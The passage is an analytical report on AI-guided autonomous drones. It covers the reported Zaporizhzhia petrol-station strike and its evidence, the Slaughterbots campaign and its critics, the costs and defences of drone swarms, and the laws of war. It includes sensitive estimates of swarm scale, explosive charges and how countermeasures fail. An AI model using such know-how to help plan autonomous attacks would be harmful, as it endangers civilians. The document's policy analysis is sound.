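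The fullest account is Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (The New York Times, 24 August 2026). Drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told him that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to this particular petrol station, and that once close, it selected its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. The drone was a Molniya, a type that normally needs an operator to lock onto the target. According to Antena 3, which published a Romanian version of Kramer's report, Russia began test flights of an AI-guided Molniya in May 2026.

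Ukrainian air-defence commanders first suspected that the drones were autonomous because those recovered in the city had Nvidia computers and no antennas. Witnesses to the attack, including the region's military governor, the city's air-defence commander and an air-defence crew on duty that day, also said that the drone had flown in a group of about six and that none had emitted a radio signal. The drones came in waves, which officials associated with Russian tests of autonomous targeting.

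The missing antenna rules out a pilot controlling the drone by radio, but it does not prove that the drone selected its own target. It could have been following a programmed route to fixed coordinates. Antena 3 gives the counterargument that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip, but this drone also navigated by camera, which requires a capable computer too. Russia's Lancet-3 loitering munition has an Nvidia Jetson computer, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. In the Lancet attacks that Bondar describes, the target is selected at a ground control station and people remain in the loop.

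The contents of the computer are better evidence. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the module was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images Russia had loaded for navigation and examine code showing which types of target, including propane tanks, the drone was trained to recognise and attack. A drone that only flies to fixed coordinates would not need that code.

The description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Kramer's colleagues examined debris themselves, but it came from two drones that had failed to explode. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news outlet in exile, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the Times article. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, but did not confirm the software or how the drone chose its target.

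The drone hit a wall, so the point of impact also doesn't show what it was aiming at. The idea that it was targeting the propane tanks is an inference from the code and the destination. The drone may still have been navigating and not yet have selected a target, in which case a navigation error killed three people.

The Ukrainian account is still plausible. Ukrainian specialists had found a similar drone, with a camera and a computer but no antenna, before 6 July, and others turned up afterwards. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 9 July 2026) covered the first confirmed interception of an AI-equipped Molniya, also over Zaporizhzhia. That drone had a separate detonation circuit that would destroy it if someone opened the top cover. Preliminary Ukrainian assessments named Russia's 50th Varyag brigade as the main operator, alongside Rubicon, a unit that tests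 new drone technology.

The people protecting the city also seem to believe the account. They have put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, Tom's Hardware reports. The sheeting would make little sense against a drone flying to coordinates.

Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI causing civilian deaths, and she called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with such systems. In April she had written that Russia kept developing its autonomous drones "despite resulting civilian casualties", which seems to refer to an earlier case. Those casualties may have been injuries rather than deaths, or she may consider only the July evidence strong enough to count as documentation.

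Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that Jetson Orin modules are consumer products for students, developers and startups, that it does not sell them in Russia, and that it did not design them for military use. The company said it cannot track modules after sale, but would act if it found a customer violating US export controls. The tracking claim is hard to dispute, since versions of the module start at $249 and many resellers stock them. Ukrainian intelligence has also reported finding a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M, with markings that date its manufacture to March 2025, after the West imposed sweeping restrictions on exports to Russia. Neither Meduza nor The Insider records any Russian response to the Times report.

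### How autonomous was the "fully autonomous" drone?

Many headlines called the drone "fully autonomous", including that of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. The phrase understates how much people had decided in advance. They chose the petrol station, loaded the terrain images, and decided which kinds of object to train the software to attack. That apparently left the software to select among a few objects at one site. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi also says that operators still appear to set the mission, the route and the general target area. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

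Russia could use this to argue that the drone was not an autonomous weapon, under the GGE's exclusion for targets chosen by people. On this argument, the operators chose a petrol station and the software only worked out where to hit it, much as terminal guidance might steer for a weak spot in a tank's armour.

The argument fails if the Ukrainians have read the code correctly. A drone that recognises propane tanks in general would presumably attack any it found. If it had drifted off course to another street with tanks behind the houses, it might have attacked those, although no operator had chosen them. Under the GGE Chair's narrow reading of the exclusion, the drone therefore seems to count as autonomous, even though its operators sent it to a single address.

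"Fully" better describes the lack of supervision. The drone had no antenna, so nobody could watch the flight, correct it or call it off. A pilot with a working video link would probably have seen the apartment building and might have seen people near the wall. It is unclear whether a Russian pilot would have turned away, since thousands of Ukrainian civilians have died in Russian air attacks, most of them killed by weapons that people aimed.

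Neither the operators nor the software targeted the three people who died. If the Ukrainian account is right, they died when the drone attacked an object that no human had selected, which meets the definition of an unsupervised killing. Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters reportedly did target people, but the evidence for that case is much weaker.

### Other reports from 2026

Ukraine has been testing similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, its recently ousted defence minister, told the Times in late July that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea over the preceding months. Antena 3 reported him as saying in the interview that the drones had aimed at fuel depots and military equipment and had killed no civilians. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks either. But the reliability of Fedorov's assurance depends on how well Ukraine could check the results. If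 the drones had no radio link, their crews could not have watched the impacts, and someone would have had to check afterwards in territory that Russia controls.

As of early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's timeline listed no killing by an autonomous drone after the Zaporizhzhia report. This is weak evidence that no new case had emerged. The institute campaigns against these weapons and would want to publicise one, but its timeline didn't mention the V2U.

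### Why a strike rarely shows who approved it

Autonomous and manual drone attacks differ in their software, which cannot be seen from outside. As Kallenborn said of Libya, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

Video footage provides a little evidence of whether a human or software was steering. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero says its Lancets have hit fast-moving targets, including Ukrainian naval drones, and the reports suggested that AI had controlled the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who watched the video told CSIS that the Lancet seemed to manoeuvre more as if a human were piloting it. This is expert opinion based on a flight path, and such opinions will become less reliable as software flies more like a human pilot or pilots leave more of the steering to software.

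Wreckage can reveal more, but a drone that works as intended destroys much of this evidence when it explodes, and the detonation circuit in the intercepted Molniya could destroy the rest. Zaporizhzhia is unusually well documented partly because several drones failed to explode and Russia had not encrypted the drones' computers.

Even with an intact drone, investigators can draw firm conclusions only in some cases. If the drone has no means of communication, nobody approved the target during the flight. The lack of a control antenna isn't enough to establish this, because a pilot can also control a drone through an optical fibre. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, has said that Russia is already testing a fibre-optic Molniya drone.

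If the drone does have a radio, the wreckage may reveal almost nothing about whether a person approved the strike. The operator may have selected the target, watched the software select it without intervening, or lost the signal five minutes earlier. Operators approve strikes on their own screens, and any record normally stays with the army that launched the drone, which would also be a problem for inspectors under a future treaty. When a Hornet dives at a truck 100 miles behind the Russian front line, for example, the Ukrainian crew may be the only people who know whether anyone looked at the truck first. Documented cases are therefore likely to involve drones without radios, while unsupervised attacks by drones with working radios go unnoticed.

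## Why do campaigners call these drones slaughterbots, and is the scenario realistic?

Campaigners took the word from *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017. In the film, tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill them in large numbers. Parts of this scenario are now close to reality. Ukraine uses thousands of cheap AI-guided drones, and some drones on both sides of that war probably select their own targets. But there is still no public evidence of a swarm that hunts particular people by their faces.

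### The film and its sequel

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had been arguing for a ban since 2015 with talks and an open letter. Russell (2022) recalls concluding that his side would need "more than PowerPoint presentations" to win. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he described meeting a senior US defence official who assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never worried about that, and he wrote a one-page outline for a film to show what did worry him. Space Digital, a British production company, wrote a script that kept little of the outline, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film.

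The film opens with the head of a fictional arms company giving a sales presentation. He shows the audience a quadcopter that fits in his palm and carries a camera, face-recognition software and a small explosive charge. The drone performs some evasive tricks, then blasts open the skull of a dummy. He says a $25 million order would be enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers later use the drones to murder members of the US Congress and students in several countries. Every drone in the film is computer-generated, but Russell says many of his colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real.

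Russell appears at the end of the film and says it shows what would happen if someone combined and miniaturised existing technologies. Common Dreams (2017) quotes him as saying that AI could bring enormous benefits, "even in defense", but that letting machines choose to kill people would be "devastating to our security and freedom".

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants autonomous weapons banned, hosted the film's launch in Geneva during the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts, which more than 70 countries attended (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). The film had over two million views within weeks, and by 2021 the Future of Life Institute was claiming more than 70 million.

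The sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out on 30 November 2021, again shortly before a UN weapons conference. Its title imitates a line of computer code. The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) describes the film's scenario, in which armies and "any group seeking to achieve scalable violence" have adopted the weapons. The film also promotes the Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

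### How the word widened

The filmmakers first called their invention a drone. According to Russell, this annoyed American officials, who use "drone" for remotely piloted aircraft and did not want those aircraft brought into treaty talks. He thinks the production team came up with "slaughterbots", one of 10 or 15 names they considered.

In 2017 "slaughterbots" referred to one imaginary product. By the time of the sequel, the Future of Life Institute was using the word for autonomous weapons of any size that use AI to "identify, select, and kill people". The institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* also treats "slaughterbots", "killer robots" and "autonomous weapons systems" as synonyms.

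A ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself is an autonomous weapon, but it is not a slaughterbot because it does not target people. The institute's policy depends on this difference, since it wants to ban some autonomous weapons, including those that target people, and regulate others. Its list of milestones includes the Zaporizhzhia drone, although that drone was reportedly looking for propane tanks and so would not be a slaughterbot by the institute's definition.

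The word "slaughterbots" appeals to campaigners because "slaughter" suggests many victims who cannot fight back, and "bot" suggests something small, cheap and replaceable. The formal term, "lethal autonomous weapon system", has none of these associations. But "slaughterbots" encourages people to picture drones hunting civilians, when most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine seem to attack vehicles and equipment.

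Critics say the scenario sounds like science fiction. Russell recalls that when he spoke in Geneva in 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why delegates were discussing science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The Future of Life Institute concedes that words like "slaughterbots" remind people of *The Terminator* and make the weapons seem far off, but it says weapons that can select and kill people by themselves are "already here". Russell adds that pictures from the film gradually replaced Terminators in news coverage, which was probably an improvement because a quadcopter looks much more like the real weapons than a Terminator does.

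The ambassador's forecast has proved wrong, since drones that can select targets appeared in well under 25 years. But the institute's claim that "slaughterbots are here" is fair only if the word means autonomous weapons in general, and people who have seen the film will probably take it to mean swarms of tiny killer drones. People also still make the *Terminator* comparison, despite the campaigners' efforts to replace it. Antena 3 quotes Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the air defence of Zaporizhzhia, as saying that we will be living in a *Terminator* film in a few years.

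### The argument from scale

Each piloted drone occupies a pilot until it hits something, so an attack by a thousand at once takes a thousand pilots, but one person could launch a thousand autonomous drones. Once a machine can decide to kill, Russell told Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want". He compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task as often as needed.

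Russell concludes that autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction that small groups could use. A swarm could kill all the men in a city, or all the members of an ethnic group, and leave the buildings intact. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, quotes a similar warning from Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, in which someone launches a million drones from the back of one truck. Russell also thinks escalation would be easier with drones than with nuclear weapons, because an attacker could go from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold.

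He hoped this argument would persuade governments unmoved by moral objections. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, after scientists warned that they would become a cheap means of mass killing and President Nixon concluded that they would make the country less safe. A powerful state has a similar interest in keeping cheap weapons of mass destruction away from everyone else.

The argument is right about pilots, though autonomy makes less difference if the attack doesn't have to happen all at once. Suppose each flight takes 20 minutes. A pilot could fly 24 drones in eight hours, so 42 pilots could fly a thousand in that time. An autonomous attack could be over in 20 minutes, before people had time to take shelter.

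Even without pilots, launching large numbers of drones takes a lot of work. If it takes one minute to unpack, arm and launch a drone, one person needs almost 17 hours to launch a thousand and nearly two years to launch a million. A container that released the drones automatically would solve this problem, but someone would have to design, build and load it.

Russell suggests that an ordinary shipping container could hold a million drones smaller than a tin of shoe polish, each with three grams of explosive. A 40-foot container has a volume of about 67 cubic metres, or 67 cubic centimetres per drone, the volume of a cube with sides of about 4 cm. So the drones might fit if the container held nothing else. Three grams also seems to be enough to kill. In 2018 a Swiss government centre tested a charge of that size on a model of a head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance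 of surviving. But a million charges would need three tonnes of explosive, so it would take a large organisation to make the swarm, even if one person might be able to launch it.

The drones would not have to be very reliable. Russell told Crowder that even 50% reliability would be fine, and later suggested sending three drones instead of one to make up for failures. If each drone succeeds half the time and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. However, identical drones often fail for the same reason. For example, a closed window that stops one will probably stop the other two.

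### What a swarm would cost

The film's $25 million would buy a million drones at $25 each. The Nvidia computer in the Russian drones starts at $249, about ten times that price.

Adding that computer to a Russian Molniya, at its initial price of about $300, gives a more realistic estimate of $549 for a cheap autonomous drone. This figure is rough because the aircraft's price may have changed and the total excludes software development costs. At the high end, Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What’s Next?* (April 2024) cites a Danish analysis that put AI-guided loitering munitions at about $50,000 each.

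| Price of one drone | Cost of 1,000 | Cost of 1 million | Number for $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 (the film's budget spread over a million drones) | $25,000 | $25 million | 1 million |
| $549 (Molniya plus computer) | $549,000 | $549 million | about 45,500 |
| $50,000 (loitering munition) | $50 million | $50 billion | 500 |

A thousand drones at the middle price cost about half a million dollars, which a well-funded armed group could probably afford. A million cost more than half a billion dollars. These are fixed-wing drones, which are far too big to fly into a lecture hall and look for a student.

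For a small attack, autonomy may not be worth the money. The computer raises the price of a $300 drone by 83% and only replaces the pilot. Russell said in 2017 that a group with a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", who would also be more effective for the time being. Some of the attacks in his film could therefore have happened without autonomous weapons.

### Scharre's objections and Russell's reply

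The film's best-known critic is Paul Scharre, who helped shape the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons and later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017), written for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he called the film effective propaganda but said it "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

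Scharre accepted that the technology existed but objected to four of the film's assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them works, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from "questionable" to "completely fanciful". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an essay by the engineering professor Robert Marks supporting Scharre's position, quotes all four in full. Scharre added that a ban would not stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology was already too common. He also doubted that a ban would even cover the drones in the film, since they were fairly good at hitting only their intended targets.

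Russell answered in January 2018 with Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes their article at length. They wrote that factories were already mass-producing the Switchblade, an American drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, designed for use against people. It still needed a radio link, but they expected production to "ramp up dramatically" once one operator could launch thousands of drones. They thought the drones would probably end up cheaper than AK-47 rifles, and much cheaper to use because nobody would have to train, house or feed a soldier for each one. They thought the Islamic State group's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion could probably buy millions of such weapons on a black market.

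At $549 each, $2 billion buys about 3.6 million drones, so their arithmetic was right if the group had spent nothing on anything else. At $50,000 each, it buys 40,000. They overstated the effect of autonomy when they called the ability to launch essentially unlimited numbers an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy", because autonomy removes the need for pilots but not for money, explosives or transport.

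Scharre and Russell both think that terrorists could build a few crude drones regardless of the law, but the danger Russell describes depends on mass production. They disagree about whether governments will order autonomous drones in huge numbers, whether the drones will then reach terrorists, and whether defences will stop them.

Scharre seems to have been right so far about what governments want, but he may have underestimated how easily they could change their minds. Ukraine reportedly used 10,000 or more Hornets in three months of 2026, or about 110 a day, which fits the forecast that production would rise sharply. But Ukraine uses them to stop Russian supply trucks, an obvious aim for an army at war. There is no sign of a government ordering palm-sized drones by the million to kill civilians, and an army at war would have few reasons to want them.

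A factory that makes drones for hunting trucks could still supply a force that wanted to hunt people. International Business Times notes that the recognition software can include "person" as a category, just as it can include "military truck". Changing the target might therefore require different software and a different warhead, but not a new factory.

### Can defences stop them?

Scharre wrote that the US government was working on ways to "shoot down, jam, fry, hack, ensnare" small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. When Crowder asked about countermeasures, Russell said he knew of none that worked. He suspected that a US Navy laser, which could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, would fail against a big swarm.

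Jammers in Ukraine often defeat piloted drones, which supports Scharre's list of countermeasures. But jamming does little to drones that navigate by camera and need no radio link, and such drones would also be hard to hack.

**Interceptors.** Ukraine has intercepted several types of Russian drone that carry AI computers, whereas the drones in the film are "unstoppable". If each of the 64 interceptors in the battery that Kokhanovskyy is building destroyed one attacker, a city would need 16 batteries to stop a thousand drones. The interceptors would also have to be in the right place. Russell told Crowder he thought that using swarms to fight swarms would mean placing defensive drones almost everywhere in advance.

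However, interceptors benefit from autonomy too. If one person can launch a thousand attacking drones, one person can also launch a thousand interceptors. The outcome depends on which side can build more, and on how much of the attack the defenders can withstand. A defence that stops 99% of the drones lets through 10 out of a thousand, but 10,000 out of a million.

Chicken wire should work against a palm-sized drone, because a three-gram charge has to go off very close to its victim. In the film, larger drones blast holes in walls to let the small ones in, and Scharre's answer was several layers of defence. Wire is less useful against a larger warhead, which can kill people behind or below the wire, as the Zaporizhzhia drone did. A city also can't put all its streets and squares behind wire.

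Defences that work at the front may not work in a city. The researcher Nicholas Weaver pointed out on the website Lawfare that governments cannot spread secret military systems over cities or put them in the back of police cars. He called defence against these drones a hard research problem and wanted governments to fund the work before they needed the results.

Russell and his co-authors compared the situation to the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. They wrote that after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were no more than 1.5% effective. This shows that even a highly motivated country can fail to defend itself for months. It is weaker evidence about drones, because engineers have had nine years since the film to develop defences, and some of them work. Still, a city facing a surprise drone attack tomorrow would probably have very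 little defence.

### Could an armed group do it?

Armed groups have already used drones that fly without a remote pilot. *War on the Rocks* describes how Syrian rebels attacked Russian bases with drones that used sensors to stay level and were programmed to fly by satellite navigation to a fixed target. But those drones could not select targets. The known reports of killings by unsupervised drones all involve forces with a government behind them.

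The parts are easy to obtain, including the Nvidia computer and object-detection software like the V2U's. An important part of the weapon is a consumer product, so Scharre's assumption about "military-grade weapons" matters less than it seemed to in 2017. The skills are also becoming more common, if Russell is right. In 2017 he thought making the software work in practice would take a good team of doctoral students and postdocs. By 2024 he was telling *Scientific American* that a system to find and kill a person was "a graduate-student project".

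This makes a small autonomous attack by an armed group believable. A large one would still need thousands of aircraft, and the group would probably have to get them from a state or a commercial manufacturer. Russell thinks a treaty could help even though terrorists would ignore it, and points to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find online, but companies have to check who their customers are and report large orders, and nobody mass-produces the weapons. Marks thinks treaties are useful only among the honourable, and he would rely on better technology instead.

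The comparison with chemicals is imperfect because small computers have thousands of innocent uses, so buying them attracts less attention than buying hundreds of tons of a chemical used in nerve gas. But mass attacks would require large orders, and an order for a million computers from an unknown customer would be hard to overlook. If armies buy tens of thousands of autonomous drones, theft and capture may be a bigger risk than secret factories.

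### Trucks, crowds and faces

The evidence for autonomous attacks on classes of objects is fairly strong. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reported in *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* ("Russian AI-controlled drone killed three civilians") that the Zaporizhzhia drone's software could recognise petrol stations as well as fuel tanks.

A mass attack on people is plausible, although nobody has documented one. If Kokhanovskyy's account of the test near Bakhmut is true, ten quadcopters have already killed two soldiers. Going from ten drones to a thousand would mostly take money and preparation. The drones would not have to cooperate, which matters because there is little evidence of truly cooperative swarms. If a thousand drones each picked one of a thousand people at random, they would pick about 632 different people, because some drones would pick the same person.

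States are better placed than terrorists to carry out such an attack because they have the factories, explosives and trained crews. A state can already kill large numbers of civilians by bombing them, but autonomous drones would let it spare the buildings, pick out a particular group, and perhaps deny responsibility, as the unknown attackers in the film do.

In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's list of milestones included no attack in which a swarm used face recognition to kill specific people. *Scientific American* described such swarms as something that "some observers fear". Russell estimated in 2017 that he could build a quadcopter within a few months that would fly into a building, find a particular person by face and "give them a rose". He thought a mass-produced, armed version would take less than two years, but only with a wartime effort like the Manhattan Project,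 which built the first atomic bombs. There is no public sign that any government has made such an effort.

Killing only the intended targets would also be harder than the film suggests. Suppose drones search a city of a million for 100 people, and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000. If the drones saw every face once, they would attack about 100 people who were not on the list, as many as were on it. A terrorist might not care, but an attacker with one victim in mind would probably still prefer a human pilot.

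Some autonomous strikes at the front have probably gone unnoticed, but a swarm that killed dozens of chosen people in a city would be very hard to overlook. The absence of reports is therefore stronger evidence that no such attack has happened.

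## Do the existing laws of war already cover these drones?

The existing laws of war cover lethal autonomous drones and already make some uses of them illegal. These laws, known as international humanitarian law (IHL), bind all parties to an armed conflict and apply to new weapons as well as old ones. Anews reports that governments disagree over whether IHL is adequate or whether they need new binding obligations. Governments that oppose a treaty say existing law is enough. Their argument is fairly strong for a drone that hunts tanks for a few minutes where no civilians live, but much weaker for one that searches a populated area for hours or one that hunts people.

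### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction, an army may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, and if destroying it at that time offers a definite military advantage. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers are protected as *hors de combat* (out of the fight) when they surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless.

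The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law contains no formula for comparing the two.

The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other rules. "Feasible" means possible in practice, given humanitarian and military considerations.

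The main written source for all three rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but the rules are also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

### What an officer must know at launch

An officer who launches an autonomous drone has to make the legal judgement before the drone has found a target, whereas the pilot of a piloted drone can look at a target and attack it moments later. The ICRC argues that each strike is a separate attack, and that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can apply the law after that. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but the ICRC's view has a precedent in the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply as soon as soldiers lay the mine. If the ICRC is right, the officer must be satisfied that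 every strike the drone might make, anywhere in the search area and at any time during the search, would be lawful, taking account of reasonably foreseeable changes.

Suppose one drone searches 5 km of road for 10 minutes, and another searches 50 km for two hours. The second searches ten times as much road for twelve times as long, so its officer has to consider 120 times as many combinations of place and time. The risk may not grow by the same factor, but the difference helps explain why the ICRC wants limits on area and duration.

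The type of target matters just as much. A tank is a military objective by nature, and it will normally still be one when the drone arrives. A civilian truck that the army has requisitioned to carry soldiers is a military objective only while the army uses it. If the army returns it to its owner an hour after the drone is launched, the truck is no longer a military objective but still matches the target profile. The ICRC says that launching an autonomous weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack, and so already illegal, if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. This reading would severely restrict the use of any drone that selects trucks by itself on a supply road.

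People are even harder to classify, because their legal status depends on what they are doing and why. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for personal gain, he remains protected, but if he is taking them to the other side, soldiers may lawfully attack him while he does it. The two thefts could look identical from above. States also have no agreed signal for surrender. Some, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as a surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. A soldier's status can also change within seconds, and this can happen long after the officer has launched the drone.

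IHL also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denial of quarter. The ICRC thinks drones that hunt people but cannot recognise surrender or serious wounds might violate this rule, especially if an army used them in large numbers. In the test near Bakhmut that Kokhanovskyy described, drones were instructed to destroy anything in an area. Even if only Russian soldiers were there, nothing in his account suggests that the drones would not have attacked one who surrendered.

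Whether an attack is proportionate can change after launch, even if the target stays the same. A tank on an empty road at launch may be parked beside a clinic 40 minutes later. The advantage of destroying it can also shrink if the bridge it was heading for has collapsed. Several states assess military advantage over an attack "as a whole" instead of strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this for some coordinated attacks, such as a raid in which drones destroy radars to breach an air-defence system. If the strikes aren't connected in this way, the advantage of each one has to justify the civilian harm it causes.

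A programmer could program the drone not to attack if it detects more than a certain number of people near the tank, but the acceptable number depends on how much the tank matters at that moment. Human Rights Watch (2024) calls recent efforts to program such thresholds into automated systems inadequate.

The duty to call off an attack is especially hard to meet with drones that have no radio link. The ICRC says that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an army from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a piloted drone could have done the job with less danger to civilians, the law may require the army to use it. An officer in Ukraine might answer that jamming made a piloted drone impractical. That would be reasonable in some places, but less so if the unit had fibre-optic drones with enough range.

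### The duty to review new weapons

Armies are supposed to ask many of these questions before they use a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This binds the states that have joined the protocol. There were 169 of them by April 2010, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), and the ICRC factsheet *Legal Review of New weapons* describes them as the vast majority of states. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews says the duty arguably binds all other states too, because no state may use illegal weapons. Article 36 applies to states, so an armed group that builds its own drones has no equivalent duty to review them.

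The ICRC guide says a review must cover both weapons bought off the shelf and those an army has modified. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse. They can also approve a weapon with conditions. A reviewer might approve a drone for use against tanks along an evacuated front line but not against trucks near a town.

Software makes reviews difficult because it changes so often. The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if a software change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Suppose an army retrains its vision model every week to keep up with enemy decoys. If each new version selects targets somewhat differently, the army needs 52 reviews a year, each with enough testing to show what the new version might attack by mistake. An army at war will be tempted to skip some of these reviews.

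Article 36 also leaves each state to judge its own weapons and does not prescribe a procedure. In 2006 the ICRC knew of only a limited number of states that had a review procedure. Reviews are useful for finding defects, but they cannot settle what the law permits. Governments interpret IHL differently, so two honest reviewers could test the same drone and reach opposite conclusions.

### The argument that existing law is enough

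The law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that international humanitarian law regulates the quality of targeting decisions and does not require a human to make them. He says the rules on precautions require an analysis, which machines may one day do as well as people or better.

The law still binds people when a drone has no pilot. The rules on precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Jensen reads this to include anyone who orders an autonomous weapon into battle. When diplomats negotiated the wording in the 1970s, the Swiss delegation complained that it could burden junior officers with responsibilities that belonged to their superiors. The broad wording stayed because most delegations wanted a single provision that covered every situation, including close combat.

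The United Kingdom argued in Geneva in 2019 that if a drone cannot meet the existing standards, its use is already illegal, and said such weapons would not be developed or used. The ICRC partly agrees. It says customary law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and that the prohibition probably covers drones whose software keeps learning after launch in ways the user cannot predict.

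The Zaporizhzhia attack shows how much existing law can do. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes to military action, and it must be presumed civilian under Additional Protocol I if there is doubt. Russian operators reportedly chose the station and programmed the drone to fly there. An investigator could therefore ask what they knew about the station and the people living around it, just as if a pilot had flown the drone. The investigator could find the attack illegal without establishing whether software selected the propane tanks.

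Supporters of autonomy add that it could save civilian lives. A frightened soldier may shoot at a man before seeing whether he holds a rifle or a shovel. A drone has no life to lose, so its designers can make it wait for a better look. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a law journal note, the US official Mallory Stewart said AI could make the use of force more accurate and help protect civilians. Jensen wants the legal standard to be the "best application possible" of the law, whether a person or a machine applies it. If a drone were better at sparing civilians, the duty of precautions might require an army to use it.

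This argument is sound in principle, but it depends on a comparison that nobody seems to have published. The hit rates from Ukraine cannot replace that comparison, since they mostly measure how well the drones steer. It is also wrong to compare an autonomous drone with a frightened soldier, because it would often replace a piloted drone, whose pilot is in no danger from the man on the screen.

### The argument that it is not enough

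Proportionality is hard to automate because there is no agreed set of right answers. To teach a model to judge it the way they teach a model to recognise trucks, engineers would need thousands of attacks labelled "excessive" or "not excessive", and experienced commanders might disagree about many of the labels. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, says such labelling "almost cannot exist by design", because the legal terms are deliberately vague. The vagueness allows commanders to take context into account, and a court or a superior to challenge their judgement later.

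Jensen doesn't consider this an insurmountable legal obstacle, and future software may prove him right. But a drone that labels objects "tank" or "truck" does not assess proportionality, so for now the officer has to do that at launch, without knowing where or when the drone will strike.

The officer can do this if the search is short and the area is empty, so IHL seems to imply limits on how long and how far a drone may search, but it does not state them. One officer might accept a two-hour search over a village road, another might allow only ten minutes over a field, and both could sincerely claim to be following the law.

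Lawyers also disagree about who must judge whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC and Jensen both start from the words about people who "plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that humans must make this judgement for each attack and may not delegate it to a machine, while Jensen concludes that the words contain no such requirement. Existing law is not clear enough, because careful readers draw opposite conclusions from the same sentence on the most important point. Governments could clarify the law without a treaty, for instance by agreeing on an interpretation, but this would be easier to abandon during a war than a treaty.

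### Who would be guilty?

Suppose an officer launches a drone to attack tanks, but it kills the passengers of a bus. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The officer expected the drone to find tanks. The engineers who trained the model had never heard of the road the bus was on, and the general who bought the drones relied on the engineers' tests. Each of them may have contributed to the deaths without the intent or knowledge required for a conviction.

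In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic call this an accountability gap. They say prosecutors would struggle to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator could not understand, and victims would face legal obstacles if they sued the programmers.

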